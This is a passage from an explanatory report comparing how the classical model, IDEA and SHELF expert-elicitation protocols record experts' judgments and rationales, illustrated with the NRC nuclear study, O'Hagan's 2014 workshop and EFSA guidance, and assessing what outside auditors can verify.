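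Expert M's final step is the hardest to check. After the model runs, Expert M compared the results with previous modelling experience and adjusted several of them, mostly by narrowing or widening ranges. The rationale does not list these changes, so someone could repeat all 100 runs and still get a different answer from the published one.

### Why a good rationale earns no weight

The NRC report combined the experts' distributions with equal weights. Cooke and Goossens published a second combination that used the classical model's scores, which were based on 23 seed variables for the dispersion panel.

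| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Weight before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1.281 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1.431 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.285 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.242 | 0.161 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.622 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 1.540 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1.506 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1.312 | 0.026 |

Cooke and Goossens write that the cut-off was a calibration score of 0.20, but this would have excluded all eight experts. Their computer output gives 0.020, which fits the weights, since only Experts 4, 5 and 8 reached it. The analysts recalculated the information score for each question, so the experts' shares of the combined distribution varied. If they had used these weights for every question, Expert 4 would have supplied 68% of the distribution, Expert 5 21% and Expert 8 11%.

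This calculation does not use the rationale. An expert could cite the best study, explain it correctly and still lose all influence by giving intervals that were too narrow. Cooke and Goossens attribute low scores to unfamiliarity with expressing uncertainty as probabilities, which scientists rarely learn to do, rather than to ignorance of the subject.

Even an expert with a good score can end up with no weight. The software tries different cut-offs for the calibration score and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the best score. On the panel that studied radioactive material in farm animals, Expert 6 had a calibration score of 0.64 and the highest information score of all seven members. The software set the cut-off at 0.75, which only Expert 4 reached, so the combined distribution was Expert 4's.

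Analysts have good reason to keep rationales out of the weights. If they graded rationales, a persuasive writer could gain influence without being well calibrated, and the analysts would have to settle the scientific arguments they had hired experts to judge. On the dispersion panel, the weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.90, compared with 0.15 for equal weights. But this comparison favors the weighted combination, because the analysts used the same 23 seed variables to choose the weights and to test the result.

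The drawback is that useful evidence can be lost. If only one expert knows of a study and that expert receives no weight, the study does not affect the combined distribution. It is recorded only in that expert's rationale, where a reader may find it.

Rationales matter more when the scores offer little guidance. On the soil and plant panel, all four experts had calibration scores of just 0.0001 on 31 seed variables, and neither combination did better. Cooke and Goossens concluded that the seed variables did not establish the desired confidence in the results. The panel on late health effects had no scores, because the values of its seed variables depended on a study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors that was not due until 2001. Readers deciding which of its eight experts to believe had to rely largely on the experts' arguments and reputations.

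Readers cannot tell from the labels alone whether the better-calibrated dispersion experts also wrote better rationales, because the NRC report identifies each rationale's writer by letter, while Cooke and Goossens identify the scores by number.

### How a comment travels through IDEA

In the IDEA protocol, experts see each other's reasons before they finish judging. For example, an expert might estimate the number of starfish on a reef and comment that a recent storm probably killed many of them. In Hemming and colleagues' procedure, the whole group receives this comment along with the anonymised estimates.

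The facilitator looks for contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true value high or low. If one expert mentions a storm, another may reply that it missed the reef, or may have a survey from the following month. The first expert can take the reply into account in the second estimate.

The question format in Hemming and colleagues' guide requires experts to provide every figure, but the guide's main text does not require each expert to write a comment, or a second comment explaining why an estimate changed.

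The rules on what to keep are also loose. Hemming and colleagues want the team to present each expert's second estimate with the group average, but they do not specifically ask it to publish the comments. They also advise teams to set a maximum period for storing data, so unpublished comments may eventually be lost.

The guide's starfish example gives no reasons for the three revisions that lowered the average. The expert with the outlying first answer might have misunderstood the units, learned of new data or deferred to the group, and each explanation would justify a different level of confidence in the second average.

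Software can produce a fuller record. Courtney Jones, Geange and colleagues (2023), in *IDEAcology*, describe a web platform built for the protocol. Before then, organisers had often collected estimates in spreadsheets and assembled the reasons and graphs by hand, sometimes during a 15-minute workshop break. Two of the platform's developers, Hemming and Anca Hanea, also helped to write the practical guide.

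When experts enter their first estimates on IDEAcology, the software prompts them for notes on their reasoning. They can also upload supporting documents. During the discussion, everyone sees the estimates side by side, each identified by a number instead of the expert's name, and can read the comment attached to each one.

In the second round, each expert sees their own original figures and comment but has to enter the figures again. The software requires a reason for changing or keeping each estimate, then locks the submitted values. Organisers can export the estimates and anonymised notes as a data file and decide whether to publish it.

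This gives an auditor one explanation from before the expert heard other views and one from after, a pair that the nuclear study's rationales lack. If the expert mentions the storm in the first note and accepts in the second that the storm missed the reef, the auditor can see which argument the expert credits for the change. The nuclear rationales contain far more science, with equations and references that would rarely fit in a comment box. A comment written for colleagues may also leave out background that an outsider does not know.

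### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An expert may make up a rationale after reaching the answer in some other way. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgments, so they offer whatever causes seem plausible.

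Unlike people choosing between identical stockings, many experts do calculations on paper or on a computer. Expert L's median for the half-kilometre question was 34, and the quantiles of 8.5 and 136 are exactly a quarter of that figure and four times it. Anyone can confirm that the published range follows from the stated rule without knowing what Expert L was thinking.

The objection is stronger against the choice of rule. Expert L may have chosen a factor of four because of the cited comparisons between models and observations, or may have felt that four was right and then cited the comparisons as a respectable defence. Expert A may have relied on familiar wind-tunnel data because of its quality, its familiarity or both. The objection is stronger still against Expert M's unlisted adjustments, because "experience" could cover almost any cause.

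Writing the rationale earlier may help a little, because an expert who brings a draft to the interview has at least set out an argument before the analysts record the final answers. On IDEAcology's example screen, the comment box is below the estimates, so an expert who follows the layout will choose the numbers first and explain them afterwards. Requiring a reason for every unchanged estimate may also encourage experts to invent a plausible one, which is less useful to a reader than an honest "arbitrarily" like Expert I's.

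The main reply to the objection is that a reason can be checked against evidence wherever it came from. If an expert states that a storm killed most of the starfish, a survey can show whether it did. Expert N's multiplier contains an error whether or not the multiplier influenced the answer. Someone who wants to know whether the evidence supports an estimate does not need to know what the expert privately thought.

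An expert's actual reasons matter to someone who wants to update the estimate. Suppose new research showed that dispersion models were twice as accurate as Expert L believed. Narrowing Expert L's range in response would represent Expert L's revised opinion only if the range had really depended on the old comparisons of the models' accuracy.

In IDEA, the group can roughly test whether a stated reason influenced an expert's estimate by refuting the reason and seeing whether the estimate changes. If it does not, the reason may not have mattered, but the expert may also have had other grounds that they never wrote down, or may have anchored on their first judgment, as Courtney Jones and colleagues note experts tend to do. A stronger test would be to randomly assign different evidence to similar experts and see whether their estimates differed in the way their stated reasons implied.

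## The SHELF record of a group's discussion and final judgment

Experts using SHELF explain their judgments aloud instead of writing rationales. The facilitator or a recorder summarises their arguments on a standard form, which also records the experts' private figures and the final distribution they approved. A reader can therefore trace a judgment from the first private figures to the published distribution, as long as the summary includes every step.

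### The two forms

A SHELF workshop starts with a form called SHELF1, which covers the time and place, the names and expertise of everyone present, any conflicts of interest and the training the experts received. The facilitator then fills in a separate SHELF2 form for each quantity of interest. The table lists the main parts of SHELF2, with details from O'Hagan's July 2014 workshop, which was part of the UK government project Horizon 2035.

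| Part of SHELF2 | Purpose | The 2014 workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Describes the unknown so precisely that every expert accepts the wording | The percentage change by 2035 in long-term physical conditions per thousand people aged 85 and over |
| Evidence | Picks out the data in the dossier that bear on this quantity | A second look at the dossier, which the group had reviewed that morning |
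| Plausible range | Sets the limits outside which a true value would be very surprising | Private limits from five experts |
| Individual elicitation | Gives each expert's private median and quartiles | A wide range of opinions |
| Group discussion | Summarises the arguments | A fairly short discussion |
| Group elicitation | Gives the probabilities the group agreed on | Three probabilities, including 0.2 for a rise of more than 4% |
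| Fitting | Describes the curves the facilitator tried and the final choice | A Student-t curve, then a shifted lognormal in its place |

The form also has room for closing comments. O'Hagan explains in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that the forms both prescribe the steps of the protocol and document what happened at each one. The facilitator works down the page, so the experts agree on a definition before they think about numbers, and they make their own judgments privately before they see anyone else's. If the facilitator skips a step, a reader will see the blank space, but a facilitator can complete every part of the form and still ask poor questions.

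SHELF1 names the experts, but SHELF2 reports their judgments and arguments anonymously. This lets experts speak more freely. But a reader who learns from SHELF1 that one expert has a financial interest in the result may be unable to tell from SHELF2 which arguments that expert made. Anonymity may also offer little protection in a small panel. Only one of the five people at the 2014 workshop was a statistician who modelled chronic disease, so a reader could probably guess who had made a technical point about such models.

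The forms have changed since the workshop, which took place between the second version of the package, which O'Hagan's *SHELF* dates to 2010, and the third, which came out in 2016. Version 4 followed in 2019 with two templates called SHELF 3, one for discrete quantities, such as a number of outbreaks, and one for quantities that depend on one another. SHELF supplies a completed example of the template for dependent quantities for facilitators to follow.

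### From the government's question to the experts' answers

The project needed the total number of long-term conditions among people aged 85 and over in 2035. O'Hagan broke this down into the rate per thousand people in 2012, the percentage change in that rate by 2035 and the population in 2035. Good data were available for the 2012 rate, and official projections covered the population, so the experts had to judge only the percentage change.

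Suppose, using invented figures, that the 2012 rate was 2,500 conditions per thousand people and the projected 2035 population was 2 million. There would be 5 million conditions in 2035 if the rate stayed the same, and a 4% rise in the rate would add 200,000. The experts' probability of a rise above 4% would then be their probability that the health service would face more than 200,000 extra conditions because of the higher rate.

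After the experts privately write down their plausible limits, a SHELF facilitator tests the limits by asking each expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. Experts who would suspect a mistake in the report can keep their limits, while those who would find it credible should widen them. The facilitator then announces the lowest and highest limits in the group and gives everyone a chance to reconsider. This could help an overconfident expert, but the experts also learn a little about one another's views before they give their medians.

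The experts next gave a median and quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely ranges. In their survival protocol, Oakley and colleagues suggest checking such answers with an imaginary bet. The expert chooses one of the four ranges and wins a prize if the true value falls in it. An expert who strongly prefers one range does not consider them equally likely and should adjust the figures.

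The software fitted a curve to each expert's answers, and O'Hagan displayed all five. He did not need a close fit at this stage, because the curves' main purpose was to show the experts where they disagreed.

He advises facilitators to let a discussion run while it produces new ideas and to stop experts from repeating themselves. They should bring in quieter members and not treat an argument as twice as strong because two people made it. He also suggests writing the main points of agreement and dispute on a flip chart. These points later go into the SHELF2 form, so the experts should confirm that the list is fair.

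### Judging for an imagined observer

Discussion can narrow differences between experts, but it rarely removes them. O'Hagan doesn't want facilitators to push a group into an artificial consensus, because nobody could say what the resulting distribution meant. SHELF facilitators therefore ask the group what a rational impartial observer would believe. Oakley and colleagues add that this observer has studied the evidence dossier. The observer favours no expert in advance but can find some arguments better supported than others.

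An expert can therefore accept a group probability of 0.2 while privately believing that 0.3 is right. The group doesn't have to average the experts' estimates. If one expert's high estimate depends on a study that the others show to be irrelevant, the observer should give that estimate little weight.

If the experts still disagree after a good discussion, the observer should be less certain than any of them. Suppose two experts each have a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, one centred on a 2% rise and the other on a 6% rise. An observer who found them equally convincing would average the two distributions. The variance of the averaged distribution is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their centres, or 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.2 points.

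O'Hagan recommends comparing the group's uncertainty with the spread of the private judgments. If this group proposed a standard deviation of 1 point for the observer, the facilitator should ask which argument had reduced its uncertainty so much. A group that has become more certain for no good reason may be showing *groupthink*, the overconfidence that can develop when people try to agree.

The facilitator also changes the form of the question, because experts who had to agree on the observer's median might simply haggle over their own medians. In the method that O'Hagan used in 2014, the facilitator chooses three values and the group agrees on a probability for each. The facilitator chooses the lowest value so that the group is likely to put the probability of the quantity falling below it at 0.2 to 0.3, and the highest so that the group is likely to give the same probability of the quantity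 exceeding it. The facilitator places the third value so that the probability below it is likely to be about 0.4 or 0.6, because experts may choose 0.5 out of laziness. SHELF does not use this method for the private judgments, where the facilitator's values could act as anchors. By the time of the group judgments, the experts have already mentioned many values themselves.

It is hard to tell whether a group has described the observer's beliefs correctly. Each expert may picture an observer who shares their own opinion, and the agreement that O'Hagan has always obtained could come partly from politeness or a wish to finish. Having outsiders act as the observer would be a partial check. Oakley and colleagues suggest sending the completed record to other experts for validation, although they may lack the panel's training in probability. If trained outsiders read the dossier and the summary but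 arrived at very different probabilities from the group's, either the group had misjudged or the summary had left out something important.

### One probability, from private answers to the final curve

The 2014 group's probability of 0.2 for a rise of more than 4% shows how important the summary can be. Only one of the five experts, Expert F, had privately given this event a probability below 0.25, so the other four must have put their upper quartiles at 4% or higher.

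The group settled on 0.2, the lowest figure that an equally weighted average of the five private probabilities could have produced. The average would have been that low only if Expert F had thought the event impossible and the other four had all answered 0.25 (4 × 0.25/5 = 0.2). The group's figure was also at the bottom of the range recommended to facilitators in SHELF's advice on choosing the highest value.

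The group may have had a good reason. Expert F might have known of a trend the others had overlooked, or the discussion might have exposed a weak assumption behind several of the higher estimates.

The facilitator next had to turn three probabilities into a complete distribution. Each standard curve that O'Hagan considered had two adjustable parameters, so none could be expected to match all three probabilities exactly. He first fitted a Student-t distribution, a symmetrical bell shape with thicker tails than the normal distribution. It did not capture the skewness in the group's judgments, which implied that the true value could lie further from the median in one direction than in the other.

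The final choice was a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. An ordinary lognormal covers only positive numbers, but the change in the rate of illness could be negative. The fitted curve therefore started at −2%, meaning the change plus 2 had a lognormal distribution.

The next table shows how the two kinds of curve differ. Only the 20% probability of a rise above 4% comes from the workshop. The other two figures given for the group are invented for this example. Both curves match the group's probabilities for values below 1% and above 4%. The Student-t has three degrees of freedom, which makes its tails thick.

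| Change in the rate | Group's probability | Student-t | Lognormal starting at −2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2% | No judgment | 4.4% | 0% |
| Below 1% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Below 2.5% | 60% | 54% | 58% |
| Above 4% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Above 8% | No judgment | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The lognormal comes closer to the group's middle judgment. The two curves give similar chances of a very large rise, but the Student-t, because it is symmetric, also gives a 4.4% chance of a fall of more than 2%. A facilitator can describe such consequences to the experts, who may find them easier to assess than the shape of a curve.

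O'Hagan pointed out that the lognormal gave no probability to a fall of more than 2%. The experts thought this might be slightly unrealistic but decided that the observer could ignore the possibility. Their decision was reasonable for a planning estimate, but it could cause trouble if an analyst later used the curve as the starting point for a Bayesian analysis, because updating on data cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

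The 85-and-over distribution also affected estimates for other ages. The experts judged the changes for people aged 40 to 65 and for those under 18 separately, and the project drew a smooth curve through the three results to estimate the changes for the ages in between. A mistake about the oldest group could therefore affect the estimates for people in their seventies.

### The missing exchange

O'Hagan thought that 0.2 looked low, given the private judgments. He reports in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that the experts had to defend the figure and gave reasons for keeping it, but the SHELF2 form records neither the challenge nor their reply. He calls this omission unfortunate and accepts that a reader will rightly wonder whether the final judgments are fully defensible.

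The omission matters because the fitted curve is sensitive to this probability. In the illustration above, if the group had given an increase above 4% a probability of 25% instead of 20%, the lognormal's probability of an increase above 8% would have been 4.8% instead of 2.5%. A planner preparing for very high demand would need to know why the group chose 20%.

Readers know about the exchange only because the facilitator, O'Hagan, later criticised his own record in an article. His account makes it less likely that the experts agreed to 0.2 carelessly, but it omits their reasons, so nobody outside the room can judge those reasons. O'Hagan also changed some details of the workshop in the article to illustrate his points more clearly. He states that the changes do not affect the work's implications for the project, but they make the article better as a teaching example than as evidence of exactly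 what the panel did.

The case also casts doubt on how far written instructions can replace experience. According to SHELF, an untrained facilitator who carefully follows the documentation should be able to run a competent elicitation. Yet O'Hagan helped design the forms and still missed an important entry. A beginner would have to manage the debate, notice questionable probabilities and take good notes at the same time, so it would be safer to have a separate recorder.

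### A group summary or separate rationales?

A SHELF summary usually contains much less technical detail than a classical-model rationale. Readers of Expert A's rationale in the nuclear study can check the equations, data choices and adjustments. In a SHELF workshop, an expert may describe a calculation in two sentences and the facilitator may record only one. A numerical slip like Expert N's multiplier could then go unnoticed, and an admission that a limit was arbitrary might seem too minor to write down.

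The summary can also omit an expert's original reasoning. By the time the facilitator writes down the arguments, everyone has seen the private estimates and heard the objections, so an expert may have dropped a poor reason or adopted a colleague's better one. Some experts may never mention the real basis for their answer, particularly if a senior colleague has just dismissed a similar reason.

Another weakness is that the person who led the debate often decides which parts of it to record. Oakley and colleagues recommend that the facilitator or recorder go over the main points before the group makes its final judgments. After the workshop, the experts receive the completed form for approval, and Oakley and colleagues suggest allowing one or two weeks to finalise it. These checks should catch a misquoted argument, but an omission is harder to notice. One of the 2014 experts could have found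 every sentence on the SHELF2 form accurate and still not remembered the missing challenge.

But separate rationales rarely show how an expert would answer an objection. In the nuclear study, Experts I and L never had to respond to each other, so readers must work out from formulas and tables why their plume estimates were so far apart. A SHELF facilitator would have asked them both about the difference. The summary could then have stated whether Expert L had a good reason for treating the air as more stable or had misread the question.

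A record of the debate also helps readers distinguish disagreement about the evidence from confusion about the task. Readers learn something about physical illness if an expert withdraws a high estimate because a colleague has produced better data, but not if the expert withdraws it after realising that the question excludes mental illness.

These benefits depend on letting experts change their judgments in response to arguments. In one NICE appraisal that Oakley and colleagues reviewed, the discussion helped to explain why the experts differed, but they could not revise their judgments afterwards, so the discussion did not affect the combined distribution.

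A team could keep much of the value of both methods by having each expert write a short rationale with the first private judgment and attaching these notes to the SHELF2 form. The notes would preserve the experts' original reasons, and the facilitator's summary would show which ones the group still accepted after the discussion. This would take more time, and some experts might defend a position more stubbornly after putting it in writing.

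Published SHELF studies often contain less than even the standard forms would provide. Of the six studies of long-term survival in Oakley and colleagues' review, five appeared to use parts of SHELF. Only two published further detail about the experts' reasoning, in their supplementary material. These two described the facilitator's role but did not explain how the facilitators guided the experts to the imagined observer's distribution. O'Hagan's record has a gap at the same stage.

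Oakley and colleagues recommend that companies report both the private and the final judgments, describe the exercise in enough detail for others to repeat its method, and publish the experts' names, expertise and conflicts of interest. They also recommend keeping individual statements anonymous, as SHELF2 does.

### A draft form for survival estimates

A newer form could record more of what happens between the private judgments and the group's decision. SHELF's *Eliciting a Distribution for an Extrapolated Survival Proportion* is a draft record for estimates of the proportion of patients who will still be alive at a time after a trial's data end. It has spaces to record a discussion of the hazard (the risk of dying), a scenario test and revisions to the individual judgments.

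In the protocol the form is based on, the experts discuss what might raise or lower the hazard before they see one another's figures. They don't have to agree, and the facilitator notes any disagreements. Oakley and colleagues work through a hypothetical example with the following private judgments of the percentage of patients who will survive to a chosen time.

| Judgment | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
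|---|---|---|---|
| Upper plausible limit | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Upper quartile | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Lower quartile | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Lower plausible limit | 0% | 8% | 7% |

The scenario test estimates survival if the hazard stayed constant from some point in the trial onwards, which in this example gives a 95% interval of 6% to 21%. Survival above 21% would probably require the hazard to fall, so the facilitator checks whether Expert C, whose upper limit is 30%, thinks it could. Survival below 6% would probably require the hazard to rise, so Expert A has to consider whether that could happen. Expert B gets no feedback from the test, because either a constant or a changing hazard could produce any value within the interval.

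Oakley and colleagues also give a rule for deciding which disagreements to discuss. A disagreement is significant if one expert's upper quartile is above another's upper plausible limit, or their lower quartile is below another's lower plausible limit. In either case, one expert gives at least a 25% chance to a range of values that another has ruled out.

By this rule, Experts B and C disagree significantly, although a summary listing only their medians would not show it because the medians are one percentage point apart. Expert B rules out survival above 15%, while Expert C gives a 25% chance that it will exceed 20%. The facilitator would ask Expert B to justify the limit and Expert C to respond.

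The experts can revise their private judgments before this discussion. They may have learned something from the talk about hazards, noticed an inconsistency in the scenario test, changed their minds after seeing a colleague's figures or realised that they had misunderstood the task. Oakley and colleagues allow these changes partly to avoid unnecessary debate.

An early revision could also prevent a useful debate. Suppose Expert B sees Expert C's answers and raises their own upper limit from 15% to 25%. The lowest upper limit is now Expert A's 20%, which is no longer below Expert C's upper quartile, so under the rule there is no significant disagreement. The facilitator may then never ask Expert C why survival could be so high. The draft form has a single space for revisions and no prompt for reasons, so the facilitator has to remember to record whether Expert B had learned of new evidence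 or had only seen a colleague's number.

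## What an outside reader can check

O'Hagan himself found and published the gap in his 2014 workshop record. Most readers get no such help, and how much they can check depends on the protocol, the team's anonymity rules and how much of the record the team publishes.

### Seven questions for an auditor

Someone tracing a published number to its origins needs answers to seven questions. The table shows how well a team could answer them if it followed each protocol's instructions and released everything it recorded.

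| Question | Classical model | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the analysts ask? | Yes: case structure and elicitation document | Yes: the definition on the SHELF2 form | Mostly: detailed wording, but no list of factors left open |
| What evidence did the experts have, and up to what date? | Partly: common reference material and any sources cited in rationales | Mostly: the dossier, but perhaps not the date of the last search | Partly: material circulated for the discussion |
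| What did each expert answer? | Yes: numbered quantiles | Yes: anonymous private judgments | Yes: estimates under codenames |
| Why did they give that answer? | Yes: a rationale from each expert | Partly: a summary of the group's arguments | Partly: any comments that experts wrote and the team kept |
| What changed after discussion? | Experts do not debate their judgments, but changes made in the interview may go unrecorded | Partly: figures from before and after, with reasons if the facilitator noted them | Partly: two rounds of estimates, with reasons optional |
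| How did the analysts combine the answers? | Yes: a weighted average | Partly: the group's agreed probabilities, which no formula produced | Yes: a formula, usually a plain average |
| Can someone else rerun the calculation? | Yes, with the seed answers and the software settings | Only the curve fitting | Yes, with the original intervals and confidence levels |

An IDEA question can specify the time, place and units but leave unclear whether experts should allow for a storm. If an expert then gives a wide interval, the reader cannot tell whether it allows for storms or reflects doubt about ordinary conditions.

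Readers can easily overlook the cut-off date for the evidence. Suppose a panel meets in May and predicts that a third of patients will survive for five years, and in June a trial reports that half did. A reader who does not know the cut-off date may think the experts ignored the trial. The SHELF1 form records when the workshop took place, but the compiler of the dossier may have stopped searching months earlier. In the other two protocols, experts also search for themselves, so each expert may have a different cut-off date.

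Analysts can also be selective about evidence. Cooke and Goossens want them to document any historical data they decided not to use and explain why. An auditor can then ask whether the study needed experts at all, and compare the experts' answers with the rejected data.

A SHELF summary may list every argument without linking any of them to a particular expert's estimates. The reader then cannot check whether the expert who gave the highest estimate relied on a weak study. IDEA comments can make this link, but only for experts who wrote them.

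Any of the records can omit an expert's change of mind. In the classical model, if an expert corrects a wind speed during the interview, the earlier answer may not be recorded. In SHELF, the facilitator may fail to write down a crucial exchange, as O'Hagan did. If an IDEA team publishes only its second estimates, readers can't see how far the discussion moved the group. Even if the team publishes both rounds, readers may not learn why an estimate changed unless the team used software that requires a reason, such as IDEAcology.

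SHELF's partial answer on combination is a deliberate choice, because the experts weigh the arguments themselves instead of using a formula.

### What it takes to rerun a calculation

Outside readers can't always redo a study's calculations from its published answers. Suppose an IDEA team reports a best guess of 10 and a lower limit of 2, adjusted to 80% confidence. The expert's original lower limit could have been 2 with 80% confidence, 3 with 70% or 4 with 60%, since all three give 2 after adjustment. To check the adjustment, a reader needs the original limit and confidence level.

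Other settings in the classical model can also change the scores greatly. One is the effective number of seed variables, which determines how strict the calibration test is. When Cooke and Goossens reduced this number from 31 to 10 for the nuclear study's soil and plant panel, the calibration score rose from 0.0001 to 0.04 for the weighted combination and from 0.0001 to 0.01 for the equal-weight combination, with the experts' answers unchanged. Cooke and Goossens forbid analysts to choose settings to improve the scores, but a reader can check whether a team followed this rule only if the team reports its settings.

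Anyone with the full data can also leave out one expert and see how much the result changes. On the panel for dry deposition, the settling of material without rain, the weighted combination used only Expert 2's judgments and had a calibration score of 0.52. Without Expert 2, the best available combination scored 0.05. Cooke and Goossens call the robustness of this result "marginal". The farm animal panel also relied on a single expert, but removing that expert only lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.64.

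Rerunning the calculations repeats the arithmetic but not the experts' judgments. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) warns in its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) that the same expert would probably give different answers on a different day, even under the same protocol. It therefore advises clients to recompute their risk assessments with slightly different distributions, such as one with a mean of 0.53 instead of 0.50. If a change this small reverses a decision, the decision depends on more precision than the experts could provide.

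### Openness and candour

An auditor would like to know who gave each answer, but experts may be less frank if everyone can find out. Cooke and Goossens give the example of a toxicologist who works for a drug company. If the study printed the toxicologist's name beside a risk estimate, readers might take the estimate as the company's position, and the toxicologist might feel obliged to give that position. Experts may also fear harassment or legal action.

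Yet Cooke and Goossens include experts' names in the data that must be open to peer review under their principle of *scrutability*. They reconcile this with the experts' concerns through six rules:

1. The study publishes the experts' names and affiliations.
2. Competent peer reviewers can see everything, including who gave which assessment, but the team does not distribute this information freely.
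3. Anyone can have the individual assessments, labelled "expert 1", "expert 2" and so on.
4. Anyone can have the rationales.
5. Each expert receives feedback on their own performance.
6. Any further published use of an expert's name requires that expert's approval.

Under these rules, the public can see that someone from a drug company was on the panel and that one of the panel's eight answers was far more optimistic than the rest. Only a reviewer can find out whether that person gave that answer. If all eight answers were similar, the conflict of interest would matter less, since removing any one answer would change little.

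The arrangement therefore depends on someone doing the review. The six rules do not specify who chooses the reviewers or whether they must report what they find. If nobody asks for the names, a study can satisfy the rules without anyone having checked for a link between the experts' interests and their answers.

Publishing each expert's name beside their answers would remove the need to trust a reviewer, and experts might take more care if their reputations were at stake. But those most worried about how their employers would react might refuse to take part or give safe answers instead of honest ones. On a contentious subject, Cooke and Goossens's compromise is probably better, provided that the team appoints an independent reviewer and publishes the reviewer's conclusions.

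SHELF's records are anonymous too, but its experts hear one another speak, so anonymity protects them from outsiders more than from colleagues. EFSA's guidance includes a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questionnaires in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers without learning who gave them. A junior expert can therefore contradict a senior one without either knowing it.

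### Matching reasons to answers, scores and names

Rationales are much less useful to an auditor who cannot tell which answers they explain. An auditor of the nuclear study can match the two because the NRC report prints each expert's tables of answers with that expert's rationale.

The tables also allow readers to find errors. One gives Expert A's estimates of how fast elemental iodine settles when the wind blows at 5 metres per second. The 95% quantile is 7 centimetres per second, but the upper bound of the whole distribution is 2 centimetres per second. An upper bound cannot be lower than the 95% quantile, so at least one figure is wrong. The expert may have made a mistake, or someone may have mistyped the table, but a reader who had seen only the panel's combined distribution could not have noticed the error.

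The tables also show which questions an expert left unanswered. Expert A gave no estimates for wet deposition, the removal of material by rain. This is consistent with Cooke and Goossens, who list scores for eight experts on dry deposition but only seven on wet deposition. A reader who knew only that the deposition panel had eight members could overestimate how many experts' estimates went into the wet deposition figures.

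Matching the NRC report's lettered rationales to Cooke and Goossens's numbered scores takes more work. A reader who has the true values of the seed variables could calculate each lettered expert's scores and look for them in the numbered list. Four of the eight dry-deposition experts have the same calibration score, 0.001, but the reader could distinguish them by their information scores.

A rationale can reveal who wrote it, even though the rules are meant to stop the public from matching names to answers. Expert A based the estimates on "prior publications by the author" and listed references. A reader who compared these with the short biographies in the same report might guess who Expert A was. An invented example in EFSA's guidance carries a similar risk. Its four experts are a transport scheduler, a public health professor, a border inspector and a food company's inspector. One anonymous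 answer mentions a check of "our logs", which makes the professor less likely than the other three to have written it.

Removing the references from the rationales would protect the experts' anonymity, but readers could no longer check the sources. It would be more honest to warn experts that colleagues who know their work may recognize them even if a number or letter replaces their name. Cooke and Goossens already require analysts to explain how the study will use experts' names before anyone agrees to take part, so analysts could give the warning then.

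Some methods also separate the reasons from the figures. In the second round of EFSA's Delphi example, a table gives the four experts' medians as 100, 200, 350 and 500 bacteria per gram of food. The first-round reasons appear beside them as an unnumbered list, and one is simply "I guess". The experts cannot be sure which median was a guess. The organisers' records show that it was Expert 2's figure of 350, so the organisers could have identified that figure as the guess without naming anyone.

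### What guidelines tell teams to report

Despite their strict principles of openness, Cooke and Goossens leave the contents of the final report to the client.

In EFSA's guidance, a working group defines the problem, a steering group writes the elicitation protocol, and an elicitation group produces a result report and feedback for the experts. Together these documents make up the technical report. An appendix on documentation also includes about four pages on a technical support document. The sequence is the same for Cooke's method, the Sheffield method and Delphi.

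EFSA designed this structure partly so that it could contract out parts of the work, but it should also help auditors. If the working group's problem definition covers bacteria in food on delivery, but the questionnaire covers bacteria in food at the border, a reader with both documents can see that the question changed from one group to the next.

For the Delphi method, EFSA wants organisers to ask for a reason with every answer when the panel or questionnaire is small, but allows them to collect reasons for only some questions when it is large. Organisers should encourage full explanations, report them and remind experts who wrote too little. The example shows why reminders are needed, since one expert gives no reason for most of the figures and another explains an upper quartile only with "Idem" (the same as before).

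Other guidelines vary widely. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) compares existing advice before setting out a protocol for the UK Medical Research Council. Its supplement, *Review of SEE guidelines*, covers 16 guidelines published between 1990 and 2018, including one for each of the three protocols. The table shows how many recommend documenting each item.

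| What to document | Guidelines out of 16 | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined judgments | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The procedure and the reasons for choosing it | 9 | Yes | No |
| Individual experts' answers | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| How the analyst fitted a distribution | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Experts' rationales | 2 | No | No |
| A list of the experts | 2 | No | Yes |
| The elicitation questions | 1 | No | No |
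| Definitions and assumptions | 1 | No | No |
| Evidence about the quantities | 1 | No | No |

The classical model has no column because its guide does not list specific items.

Guidelines favour collecting rationales much more often than documenting them. Of the 16, seven recommend collecting them, eight imply it and one treats it as optional. Only two recommend including them in the documentation, and one more mentions this as a possibility. An organiser could follow most of these guidelines and use the experts' reasons during the exercise, but give outside readers only the numbers.

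The counts probably make the advice look worse than it is. The reviewers judged SHELF by a 2018 description, but SHELF's forms have spaces for the definition, the evidence and the group's arguments. They also did not count EFSA's Delphi method among the guidelines that recommend documenting rationales, although EFSA asks organisers to report experts' full explanations. Some guidelines may have left out the wording of the questions because their writers thought it too obvious to mention.

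External checks are rare in the advice too, with only three of the 16 guidelines recommending that outside reviewers examine the process or the results. Cooke and Goossens's scrutability principle makes such a review possible, but their guide is not among the three counted in the supplement.

Bojke and colleagues found little empirical evidence for almost any choice the guidelines recommend. Their own protocol is flexible on many points, so two teams can follow it and make different choices. The University of York offers companion materials called STEER (Structured Expert Elicitation Resources) to help health analysts plan and report an elicitation. Such materials can make it easier to keep a record, but a team still has to publish the record.

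### How much teams actually report

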